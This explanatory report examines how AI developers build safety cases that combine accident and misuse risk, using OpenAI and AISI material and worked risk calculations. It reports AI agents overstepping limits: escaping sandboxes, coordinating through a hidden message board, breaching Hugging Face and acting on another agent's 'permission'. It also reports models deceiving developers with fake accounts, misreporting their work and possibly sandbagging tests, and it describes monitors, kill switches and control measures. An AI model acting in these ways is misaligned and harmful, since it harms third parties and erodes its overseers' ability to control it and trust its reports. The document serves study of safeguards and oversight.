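In November 2026, OpenAI described four layers of protection:

- Alignment is meant to make the model behave as its developer intends.
- Security and sandboxing limit the files, tools and networks that the model can reach.
- Blocking safeguards, such as classifiers, judge users' requests and the model's actions and stop the dangerous ones.
- Monitoring and response detect unusual behaviour so that someone can investigate and intervene.

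If one layer fails, the others are supposed to prevent the harm, limit it or alert someone. Each layer can reduce both accident risk and misuse risk, but OpenAI relies on different layers at different stages. The table is based on a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

| Stage | How people use the model | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and testing in isolated environments | Sandboxing and monitoring |
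| Internal use | Staff do real work with it outside those environments | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| Public release | Individuals and organisations use it widely | Alignment, classifiers and investigation afterwards |

OpenAI thinks that during research it cannot yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm. The model may not have finished its safety training, and it carries out huge numbers of actions that no person checks individually. Once staff use the model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. OpenAI first tests the model's alignment and monitorability, then runs the same cyber and biology classifiers that it uses for the public.

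Internal use can also reveal problems that the tests missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* reports that limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks exposed new kinds of failure. The company paused access while it built new tests and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* describes an unreleased OpenAI model that published its benchmark results on GitHub, a site for sharing code, after OpenAI had told it to keep them private.

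After public release, the developer also has to deal with users trying to cause harm. OpenAI's investigators, both people and AI agents, look across accounts for cyberattacks, weapons work, distillation and misbehaviour by the model itself. This investigation supports both the accident and misuse arguments, so a developer who cites it in both should state that the evidence is shared.

Because the protections change between stages, evidence from one stage may not apply to the next. A model that caused no harm in a sealed environment may have been safe only because it couldn't reach anything. A developer can't use that record to support releasing a version with web browsing without also showing that alignment and the classifiers can provide the protection the sandbox did.

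An incident on 20 September 2026 shows how one safeguard can compensate when another fails. An agent in training got around the block on internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the job after two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks in two independent layers.

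Monitoring worked here, but slowly. OpenAI has since introduced Control Room, a central system that can cut off a research job's access to the model within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. If staff spent most of those two and a half hours deciding what to do, a faster switch would have helped little. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, adds that Control Room denies all requests if it fails, and that every research job in which a model acts as an agent needs an approved safety case. But the system runs on OpenAI's research infrastructure, and the public product has separate arrangements for taking models down, so a release case can't apply the 35-second figure to that product without separate evidence.

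### When better alignment helps a malicious user

A safeguard against one risk can also increase the other. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. They are writing about artificial general intelligence, which they define as hypothetical AI that is better than humans at virtually every kind of thinking. They say the same trade-off might exist for current systems, with less severe risks on both sides.

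Their argument has four steps:

1. In a narrow technical sense, a model is aligned if it tries to do what its designers or users want.
2. Some of those people may want to cause harm.
3. To carry out a harmful plan with a model, a person needs the model to pursue that person's goals reliably.
4. Making the model better aligned with such a person therefore makes it more useful for the plan.

A developer can't avoid this problem by leaving the model misaligned. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think a misaligned AGI might try to take power from humans, because power is useful for almost any goal. They first present this as a dilemma but conclude that it is a trade-off. Its severity depends on circumstances and needs empirical study.

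The argument that alignment can increase misuse risk applies most directly to a model that does whatever its user wants. If the model follows its developer's rules instead, a malicious customer gets less help, but a malicious employee who can change the rules gets more. The argument applies least to a model that tries to avoid harming people, whoever gives the orders. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that, at least in principle, some approaches to alignment need not increase misuse risk. But someone would still have to decide what counts as harm, and a model that was wrong about this might resist correction.

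The third step may also be weaker for current models than for the AGI in the paper. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung say only that a person needs "sufficiently" aligned AI, and an attacker may not need much alignment. Suppose misaligned behaviour ruins 30% of a criminal's attempts. If the attempts are independent, a criminal who makes three has about a 97% chance that at least one succeeds. The hospital can't rely on repeated attempts, because a single wrong deletion may be permanent. So leaving a model unreliable would do little to stop misuse and would make accidents more likely.

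Refusal training can improve one kind of alignment and reduce misuse at the same time, since a model that learns to refuse weapons requests is better aligned with its developer and less useful to a terrorist. But the trade-off between alignment and misuse risk remains when requests look innocent. If an attacker divides a project into ordinary-looking tasks, a model that follows instructions more faithfully will do each one better. Refusal training also gives no lasting protection against someone who steals the weights, because the thief can train the refusals away.

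Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung propose addressing this problem through robustness, AI control and especially good governance. For a release case, robustness would mean that jailbreaks don't easily change the model's behaviour. Control would include classifiers, monitoring and access limits that work even when the model can't be trusted. Governance would cover who may use the model and who may change its safeguards. These proposals suggest that the developer should keep improving alignment and strengthen misuse safeguards as it does so.

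The accident and misuse teams should both test every major change to alignment training. Suppose a new version exceeds its instructions in 1% of tasks instead of 5%, but helps with 15% of disguised harmful requests instead of 10%. The accident team can report an improvement, but the misuse team has to show that the classifiers stop the extra harmful help. If they don't stop it, the change has reduced accident risk but increased misuse risk.

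### Testing models without refusals

A model's refusals can hide its abilities, so developers often test "helpful-only" versions, which lack the guardrails of the released model. These versions give the misuse team better evidence but create new risks. Transformer warns that a malicious employee could use an unrestricted model for an attack, and that outsiders could get hold of one because AI companies' security is poor. Such a model could also cause harm that nobody intended, and the misuse team might not plan for this because it trusts the people running the test.

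OpenAI's July 2026 incident began with evaluations of this general kind. The company was running ExploitGym, the hacking exercises described earlier, to measure its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. It turned off the production classifiers and placed the models in a sandbox without direct internet access, but they could still reach an internal service that supplied software packages.

Two models took part in the attack. The main one was a research model of about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never intended to release it. The other was GPT-5.6 Sol, running without classifiers and with reduced safeguards. The table summarises the account in OpenAI's technical report.

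| Date | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Left messages for each other in the package service during training, and reached the internet | An internal team noticed some of this activity |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator control of the package service | Responders traced an alert to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | OpenAI took it offline, made repairs and resumed the tests |
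| 8–10 July | Got back onto the internet, set up a new message board and shared 14 publicly exposed Hugging Face credentials | OpenAI had not yet detected the new activity |
| 11–13 July | Ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production server workers, gained administrator-level access and downloaded four private code repositories | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible |
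| 19–21 July | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led OpenAI to investigate, contact Hugging Face on 20 July and disclose its role on 21 July |

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets, and the agents were looking there for help with their exercises. Of the 898 exercises, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and OpenAI found that these made up 93% of the exercises the agents discussed on their message board. Most agents already had the correct answer by cheating, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They continued the attack because they thought the grader would also check how they had found the answer. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

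This was an accident, since no human intended the attack. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that the company's chief executive said he saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part. But the agents took credentials and private data from a company that had no part in the test. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its own customers' data. California later sued OpenAI, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general called the break-in one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control".

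Some agents wrote that the activity was unethical and refused to join in. One hesitated to attack Hugging Face because its task did not cover outside systems, but it went ahead after another agent posted a message giving permission. The misuse team should note this, because a criminal who could post where agents read might deliberately give the same permission.

### What would have stopped the agents

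OpenAI later tested several safeguards that had not been running. Its production software and system prompt (the standing instructions given to a model) could reduce attacks on infrastructure by more than a hundredfold. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. OpenAI's current monitoring of written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

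OpenAI got these results after using what it had learned from the incident to make its monitor better at detecting this type of behaviour, so the monitor might do worse against a new kind of failure. OpenAI also describes some of the experiments as preliminary.

The hundredfold reduction came from changing the software around the model and telling it to stay within bounds. These measures mainly protect against accidents, so the reduction doesn't show what the missing misuse safeguards would have done. OpenAI says its classifiers would also have flagged the models' ExploitGym answers as unsafe. But ExploitGym asks a model to attack software, so classifiers that block cyberattacks would probably flag the assigned work too. Turning them on might have prevented the incident only by making the test impossible. To find out how much each safeguard contributes, OpenAI would have to repeat the evaluation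 in a secure environment and restore the safeguards one at a time.

Training also contributed. OpenAI found that agents had increasingly probed systems outside their tasks during one of the main model's training runs, and that training had sometimes rewarded this. Better safeguards during the test would have reduced the harm but left the model with the same tendencies.

Monitoring also would not have been enough without a clear rule for when to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several warnings. People who received the June alert linked it to the right evaluation but let the run continue. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

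Developers may be tempted to leave some tests unmonitored because monitoring takes computing power. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* gives an estimate that OpenAI's monitoring adds 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. Before the incident, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the uses it considered most dangerous and did not monitor these evaluations. Tests that deliberately remove safeguards from a capable model should be a high priority for monitoring.

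### The AI Security Institute's tests without classifiers

AISI has since tested models with their classifiers or other safeguards turned off, including in the July runs described earlier. Its September and December results cover OpenAI's models. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker reaches a target by tampering with software the target gets from someone else.

| Test in 2026 | Setting | What AISI counted | Result |
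|---|---|---|---|
| July | One cyber challenge, with access to the real internet | Runs in which a model acted against real targets | 10 of 122 runs; Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions |
| September | Security task in a simulation | Runs with a complete supply-chain attack outside the permitted area | GPT-6 Astra: 29.2%; GPT-5.6 Sol: 6.3%; GPT-5.5: none |
| December | Simulated company network with strong defences and no internet access | Runs in which the model took control of its assigned target | GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12; GPT-6 Astra: 11 of 11 completed runs; GPT-5.6 Sol: none |

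The September test mainly concerns accident risk, because nobody had asked for the supply-chain attacks. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra created false identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. It still sometimes completed an attack after AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to certain local systems.

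Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even after noting that the reply was probably automated. Asking for permission is a safeguard only if someone who can refuse reads the request. A customer who leaves an agent running overnight with automatic replies would have the same problem.

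The September results are also useful to the misuse team, because a model that can deceive developers without being asked could probably deceive people for a criminal.

In the December test, AISI told the models to take over a particular part of the network, so success is evidence of skill but little evidence of whether they would exceed their instructions. The designers had not planted a route for the models to find. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives median times of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra, at costs of $168 and $429. Mathur reports the run counts in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. A model that succeeded in 12 of 12 runs could still have a true success rate as low as about 78% under the same conditions, at the 95% confidence limit.

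The conditions also favoured the models. No security team was watching, AISI had turned off one of Windows' protections, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had planned. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the results don't prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, so the misuse team can't use the success rate to estimate uplift.

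### From these tests to the released product

TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that OpenAI responded to the December results by saying that AISI had tested a pre-release version, that the released model had stricter safeguards, and that wider access required extra vetting. This is a fair point about misuse by ordinary customers. The tests show roughly what an attacker could do after getting past the safeguards or stealing the weights, and the developer has to estimate separately how likely either is. The results aren't an upper limit, because AISI thinks better tools, a larger budget or human guidance could improve them.

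For accidents, the developer also has to account for what the safeguards would stop. If the classifiers stopped 99% of attacks like those in the September test, the 29.2% rate would fall to about 0.3%, or 29 completed attacks in 10,000 similar tasks.

That calculation assumes that the model would behave the same way outside a simulation, which AISI names as the main limitation of its September results. It also assumes that the classifiers catch attacks the model devises itself as often as they catch requests from criminals. They may not, because a polite comment from a fake account contains no harmful request. The developer could run its classifiers on the recorded transcripts, much as OpenAI did with its reviewing model after the July incident. This would show what the classifiers flag, but not whether the model would stop after a block or look for another way.

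The September results also conflict with OpenAI's own tests. In AISI's simulation, GPT-6 Astra completed unauthorised attacks more than four times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's hidden-flag test, described earlier, Sol often attacked infrastructure outside its task and Astra never did. OpenAI has been training models to avoid the failures of July, so Astra may have learned to behave well in similar situations without learning the wider rule. Differences between the tests could also explain the conflict. Until someone finds the cause, the developer shouldn't use the lower rate alone in its accident argument.

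The tests without classifiers may be most relevant to vetted customers. OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives approved cyber defenders access to more advanced capabilities, according to 日本時事新聞. If fewer classifiers run for these customers, their version is closer to the one AISI tested than to the public product. The developer should test that version separately for unrequested attacks, with the tools and permissions the customers will give it.

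## Adding up the remaining risk and setting the release conditions

After testing each version of its model with the safeguards that version will have when released, a developer has to decide whether the remaining risk is low enough for release. The acceptance criterion has to cover accidents and misuse together, because the risk from each could be acceptable on its own while the total is too high.

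### The kinds of acceptance criterion in use

Large developers mostly start from capability thresholds. When a model reaches the High threshold in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, staff have to write a Safeguards Report. It sets out the ways harm could occur, which safeguards address each one, how well they work, and how much risk remains. An internal group of leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, can then recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find the safeguards insufficient. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

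A threshold determines when the developer needs safeguards, but it doesn't set how much risk may remain once they are running. It also leaves out risk from models below the threshold. A model that falls just short of the thresholds for biology, cyberattack and self-improvement could be more dangerous overall than a model that barely crosses one of them, yet it might not need a Safeguards Report.

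Thresholds are less settled for accidents than for misuse. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has three tiers for loss of control. At the middle tier, a model does complex work about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its reasoning. But OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, apart from the parts on self-improvement, and says they may change substantially. If an accident team relies on them, its criteria could change by the next release.

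Anthropic gives each threat model a verbal rating, such as "low", and nobody can add these ratings up. If "low" meant anything up to one in 1,000 a year, three low risks could total three in 1,000 a year, and a reader couldn't tell from the ratings whether Anthropic would still call that low.

Developers also compare their models with others already available. If another company releases a model with High or Critical capability and weaker safeguards, the *Preparedness Framework* lets OpenAI relax its own requirements in that area. It may do this only if the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other company's. These conditions limit how far OpenAI can lower its requirements in response to a competitor, although its standard still depends partly on what the competitor does.

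A numerical limit is the highest acceptable probability of a given severity of harm. Stelling and colleagues argue that a developer without an explicit limit still sets one implicitly through its choice of safeguards, but outsiders can't examine that limit or see when it weakens. They propose connecting the limit to test results through "if-then" rules. If a model reaches a certain score on a dangerous task, its safeguards must reach a certain level of performance, or the developer pauses. All twelve companies they assessed scored below 25% on defining their risk tolerance, often because they used words like "severe" and "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

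### Whether anyone states a total

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as published in July 2025, comes close to requiring a total risk estimate. A developer that signs it must determine whether each systemic risk it has identified is acceptable, and whether the overall systemic risk is acceptable. The developer must allow a safety margin and justify its method, but it defines its own tiers or other criteria, and the Code sets no number for the overall risk.

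OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* partly to meet the Code. To decide whether to accept residual risk, OpenAI reviews the tiers for each risk category and adds safety margins. For example, it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it had no direct evidence that they had but couldn't rule it out. It also documents why it considers the risk acceptable and which foreseeable changes would invalidate that judgement. If the residual risk is too high, it doesn't deploy the model without further safeguards.

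The framework's section on accepting risk sets no numerical limit and gives no method for combining the risks from cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control into one figure. The *Preparedness Framework* comes a little closer to a combined figure, because a Safeguards Report covers the risks from both malicious users and misaligned models in a particular deployment, but OpenAI doesn't ask for those risks to be added together. Anthropic also keeps its ratings separate. Given the scores from Stelling and colleagues, other companies probably don't publish a total either, though a company could calculate one privately.

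### A worked example

Suppose, using illustrative figures, that a developer will accept a risk of one in 1,000 a year (0.001) that its release causes severe harm. The misuse and accident teams rely on the same tests. If those tests are sound, the remaining misuse risk and accident risk are 0.0001 each. But there is a 5% chance that the tests are unsound, perhaps because the model recognised them and held back. If they are unsound, the misuse risk is 0.005 and the accident risk is 0.01.

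Each team has to average over both possibilities:

*misuse risk* = 0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.005 = 0.000345

*accident risk* = 0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.000595

Both results are below the limit, and so is their sum, 0.00094. But each argument gives a risk of 0.0001 if the tests are sound, so someone who read the two separately would have expected a total of 0.0002. The actual total is nearly five times as high, and about 80% of it (0.00075) comes from the possibility that the shared assumption of sound tests is false.

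The developer also has to allow for threats that neither argument covers, such as ones nobody thought to list. If it estimates that these add 0.0001 to the risk, the total rises to 0.00104 and exceeds the limit, even though each argument passes on its own.

The sum is an upper bound because it counts years in which both harms happen twice. If the two harms occurred independently whenever the tests were unsound, correcting for this would lower the total by only about 0.0000025, and the total would still be too high.

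In this example, more work would help most if it addressed the case where the tests are unsound. If both teams halved the risk that remains when the tests are sound, the total would fall only from 0.00104 to about 0.00095. Halving the chance that the tests are unsound would lower it to 0.00067. The developer could get almost the same result by halving the damage in the unsound case, using safeguards such as limits on what the model can reach, which work however well the model hid its abilities.

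A developer could make the shared limit easier to manage by dividing it in advance, for example into 0.0004 for misuse, 0.0004 for accidents and 0.0002 for everything else. The misuse argument would then pass at 0.000345, but the accident argument would fail at 0.000595. The accident team would know it had to reduce its figure or ask the misuse team to give up part of its allowance.

### How much depends on the 5%

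The table changes only the chance that the tests are unsound. The total includes the 0.0001 for threats outside both arguments.

| Chance that the tests are unsound | Misuse risk | Accident risk | Total | Within the limit of 0.001? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0003 | Yes |
| 1% | 0.000149 | 0.000199 | 0.000448 | Yes |
| 2% | 0.000198 | 0.000298 | 0.000596 | Yes |
| 5% | 0.000345 | 0.000595 | 0.00104 | No |
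| 10% | 0.00059 | 0.00109 | 0.00178 | No |
| 20% | 0.00108 | 0.00208 | 0.00326 | No |

The release decision changes at an estimate of about 4.7%. A team could release the model if it estimated 4% but not if it estimated 5%, and it is hard to imagine evidence that would show which estimate was right.

There is no useful record of how often a full set of safety tests misleads a developer. Compiling one would require knowing which past sets were misleading, and a model that successfully held back during testing would be missed. Experiments in which researchers hide an ability and then try to recover it give some idea, but the researchers chose what to hide. Signs of trouble are also hard to convert into a percentage. GPT-6.2 Astra's greater evaluation awareness is a reason to raise the estimate, but nobody can say whether 5% should become 6% or 30%.

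The risks in the unsound case are at least as hard to estimate, because they concern abilities and behaviour that the tests failed to measure. If the accident risk in that case were 0.03 instead of 0.01, the total would almost double, to 0.00204, with the 5% unchanged. Tests can also be partly unsound. For example, a model might hide only its skill in chemistry, which would affect the misuse argument far more than the accident argument.

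These difficulties make it easy for a team that wants to release the model to adjust its risk estimate. It could lower the estimate from 5% to 4% in good faith, and no reviewer could prove it wrong. A developer can reduce this temptation by setting the release rule before it sees the results. For instance, the rule could require the total risk to stay within the limit even at the pessimistic end of the experts' range. If the range in the example ran from 1% to 10%, the model would not meet this rule.

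The developer can also try to rely less on the estimate. For a model that may be sandbagging, the *Preparedness Framework* suggests using a conservative upper bound on what it could have scored. If a model can undermine its safeguards, OpenAI wants the argument about those safeguards to hold up anyway. Both measures make part of the doubt about the tests explicit in the arguments, where someone can examine it.

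So the calculation is more useful for finding the claim that matters most than for producing a trustworthy total. In this example, it would give the developer reason to stop refining the two arguments and work on the tests.

### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 and build it into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). On 28 September the company said it would not do so. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in a statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what work it had done (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*).

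Both complaints concern the model's own behaviour during ordinary work, so OpenAI decided this case on the accident argument. None of the reasons it gave involved criminals. The decision also went beyond the April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, which doesn't directly require misalignment safeguards for an external release.

OpenAI didn't publish the level the model missed. Jain told the Wall Street Journal, in a passage Zvi quotes, that the model had regressed from GPT-6 Astra in these two areas, so the criterion may have been partly a comparison with that earlier model. Without figures, outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.1 Astra failed narrowly or by a wide margin.

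Jain also described a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and avoiding "laziness", which is giving up when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. At the hospital with the old backups, a lazy model might stop at the first permission block and leave the job undone, while a more determined one might look for an administrator's password. The accident criterion therefore reduces the useful work a model does, much as strict refusals do in the misuse argument.

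It is hard to know how much safety alone influenced the decision. According to Zvi, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, treated the decision on CNBC as part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. A model that misreports its work is a bad product as well as a risk, so this case is little guide to what OpenAI would do with a model that customers badly wanted and that failed only a test for some rare catastrophe.

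Holding back the release also left part of the accident risk in place. OpenAI hopes to train later models from the same base model. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* adds that the company didn't say whether it would keep testing GPT-6.1 Astra internally, and that most known incidents with rogue agents had happened during internal evaluations. Withholding a model protects customers and keeps it from ordinary criminals, but it doesn't reduce the risk of an agent escaping from a test, so the developer needs a separate limit for continued internal use.

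### Why OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra and a smaller model, GPT-6.2 Sol, seven weeks later. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated 17 November. Both models are rated Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra is also the first model OpenAI has released with a High rating for self-improvement.

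These ratings describe the model's capabilities, so they can't be compared directly with the complaints about GPT-6.1 Astra's tendencies, though they sound worse than anything OpenAI said about that model. Under the April 2025 framework, a High rating for self-improvement means the model is as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. The only safeguard the framework's table requires at that level is stronger security.

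A Critical rating is more serious. Under the same framework, OpenAI had to halt further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. The company had already faced this problem with GPT-6 Astra, its first model with a Critical rating. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the rating means the model can, with the right tools, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI strengthened its protections against cyber abuse and unauthorised actions. By November, OpenAI no longer treated a Critical rating as a reason to stop, and attached conditions instead.

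The main changes and conditions for GPT-6.2 Astra come from system card passages that Zvi quotes and from OpenAI's account of its work against distillation.

| Change or condition | Argument that it supports |
|---|---|
| At launch, only a separately approved group, Daybreak Red, can get a version with fewer cyber refusals | Misuse, though this version may raise accident risk for those customers |
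| Vetted customers have access only for an approved field and use, with monitoring and limits on the most dangerous help | Misuse |
| OpenAI adjusted the model's refusals after finding weaker resistance to jailbreaks | Misuse |
| New safeguards make it harder to extract the model's hidden reasoning | Misuse, through distillation |
| OpenAI expanded its monitoring for misaligned behaviour | Accident |
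| OpenAI strengthened containment during internal training and testing | Accident, inside the company |

Most of the conditions on customers' access concern misuse. Because the model was rated Critical, OpenAI could not argue that it would be of little help to a hacker. The misuse argument therefore had to depend on safeguards, and this argument seems to have determined who could get which version. The accident argument had an easier standard to meet. OpenAI reports that both new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, so in effect it compared them with a model the public could already use.

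That comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. Zvi objects that alignment tests are becoming more misleading as the challenge grows, so similar scores mean that OpenAI is losing ground. In the worked example's terms, the risk if the tests are sound stayed about the same, but the model is better at evading monitors, which probably raised the chance that the tests are unsound. If so, the total risk rose even though the scores did not.

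The two decisions are also hard to reconcile on honesty. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it misreported its actions, and GPT-6.2 Astra's tendency to leave out known obstacles looks like a milder fault of the same kind. OpenAI may have had good evidence that the omissions were rarer or less harmful. To show that it applied the same standard both times, it would have to publish the rates of these faults for all three models on the same tests, and the rate at which it would refuse to release a model.

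### What restricted access buys

There is some disagreement about how restrictive the conditions on GPT-6.2 Astra are. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* objects that OpenAI limited its most capable cyber model to vetted security teams, then put comparable abilities on open sale two weeks later. The earlier model was apparently GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI's *Safety* page dates to 5 November. PYMNTS concludes that banks must assume attackers have the same tools as defenders.

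PYMNTS overlooks the difference between what a model can do and what it will help users do. An ordinary customer of GPT-6.2 Astra gets a model with Critical cyber capability that is supposed to refuse the most dangerous requests, and only Daybreak Red customers get one with fewer refusals. But PYMNTS would be right about any attacker who can get past the refusals and classifiers. The restriction is only as effective as those safeguards, and OpenAI had to repair this model's jailbreak resistance before release.

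OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra both by customer and by task. According to *OpenAI's new Astra model can code better* in The Indian Express, the company gave the model to a limited set of organisations on 3 September and planned to let paying customers in over the following days. The general version would review code for security flaws but refuse to write a working exploit to prove that a flaw was real. A few days of limited access can reveal frequent errors, but little about attackers who need weeks or a mistake that occurs once in 100,000 uses.

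Each restriction also makes the model less useful to some legitimate users. A hospital's own security staff might need a working exploit to persuade their managers to repair an old system, and without vetting they can't get one from the model. If OpenAI restricted all of GPT-6.2 Astra, customers could lose better performance at a lower cost. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says that the model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost, and that its prices for developers are 20% lower. Lower prices also encourage more use. If customers gave the model 50% more tasks and its error rate stayed the same, they could expect about 50% more accidents.

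The next table extends the worked example, again with illustrative figures. The developer considers three ways of releasing the same model.

| Release | Useful work, compared with open release | Misuse risk | Accident risk | Other threats | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open to everyone | 100% | 0.000345 | 0.000595 | 0.0001 | 0.00104 |
| Vetted customers only | 40% | 0.000069 | 0.000298 | 0.0001 | 0.00047 |
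| Open to everyone, but a person must approve irreversible actions | 85% | 0.000345 | 0.000298 | 0.0001 | 0.00074 |

Vetting removes 80% of the misuse risk in this example. It cuts use by 60% but accident risk by only half, because the vetted customers run the model with fewer classifiers and wider permissions, which raises the accident risk per use by 25%. Human approval also halves the accident risk, but it doesn't reduce misuse risk because malicious users would approve their own attacks.

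Both restrictions bring the total under the limit, but approval preserves more than twice as much useful work as vetting. A developer that considered only misuse would have chosen vetting and given up most of the benefit unnecessarily. If the misuse risk alone had been above 0.001, though, approval prompts could not have made an open release acceptable. The developer therefore needs to know which source of risk contributes most to the total before choosing a restriction.

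The remaining risk also depends on whether each restriction still works if the tests were wrong. Vetting customers doesn't require the model to be honest, so it still helps if the model hid its abilities during testing. An approval prompt is more fragile because the person approving the action relies on a description of it, and a model that leaves out known obstacles may write a misleading one. The software around the model should therefore generate the prompt from the command itself.

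Customers and the developer gain from a wider release, while the victims of an attack or an escaped agent may never have used the model. Zvi, writing about incidents during training, suggests that some expected interference with outsiders would be acceptable if OpenAI could easily pay for the possible damage and did so, but not if the damage had no such limit. Compensation might therefore justify accepting more small accidents after a release too, but it can't justify accepting a higher risk of catastrophe, because no company could pay for one.

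The developer should write each restriction into the top claim, along with who may lift it and what the total risk would be without it. In the example, removing the approval requirement would return the total to 0.00104. A product manager who wanted to drop the approval prompts because customers found them annoying would then know that doing so would put the release over its limit.

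## Reviewing the case before release and revising it afterwards

A limit on total risk gives little protection if the people who want to release the model also decide whether the safety case shows that the model meets it. They have spent months on the arguments and will tend to read a weak step charitably. A reviewer should instead assume that the model is unsafe and look for the claim that is easiest to refute.

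### How to attack a two-part case

A claim may be false. Even if it is true, the evidence for it may be unreliable, or may be sound but support only a narrower claim. A reviewer can test each major claim, including the interaction claim, for all three problems. The table gives invented examples.

| Claim | How it could be false | Why the evidence could be unreliable | Why sound evidence may not be enough |
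|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse: the classifiers stop weapons requests | Someone is selling a jailbreak privately | The model that graded the red team's answers was too lenient | The red team asked openly harmful questions, and attackers disguise theirs |
| Accident: the model stays within its permissions | Staff logs show it using a password that it found | The model recognised the tests | The tests set clear boundaries, and customers give vague instructions |
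| Interaction: neither argument relies on a false claim in the other | An agent can edit the classifiers | Each team signed the list of shared claims without checking it | The teams compared their claims but not the software that runs their tests |

The developer may already have listed some of these weaknesses. Anthropic's August report, for example, lists limitations of its misalignment argument, including the possibility that models have stronger covert abilities, or recognise tests more often, than the company believes. Either would also weaken the misuse argument, so a reviewer should check whether the chapters on weapons allow for both.

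A safety case usually faces more possible objections, or defeaters, than anyone has time to investigate. In 2025, Barrett and co-authors studied how much confidence a frontier safety case can support, using the example of an inability argument about cyberattacks. They found it hard to put a number on confidence, but trying to do so could still improve the case. They also proposed a way for developers to decide which defeaters to investigate first.

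A simple calculation shows why the attempt helps. The argument about one red line at the start of this report needed five claims, A to E. Suppose a reviewer is 95% confident in each. The chance that all five are true is about 77% if the claims fail independently, 75% if no two ever fail together, and 95% if all five fail only when one shared assumption fails. If a claim fails, the model might still be safe, but the argument would no longer show it. The reviewer can then ask which claim they could become much more confident in with another week's work.

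The reviewer can trace a shared assumption by asking both teams the same question separately, such as which traffic the monitors cover. If the misuse team answers "all customers" and the accident team answers "everything", at least one of them needs to correct its argument. If they agree, the reviewer should still ask for a record from the monitoring system, because both teams may have copied the same out-of-date diagram.

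The reviewer should also check that the interaction claim has one named owner. For every claim in one argument that the other relies on, the owner should know who last checked it, when, and how much the total risk would rise if it were false. If the developer names two team leaders or a committee instead, the reviewer should send the case back.

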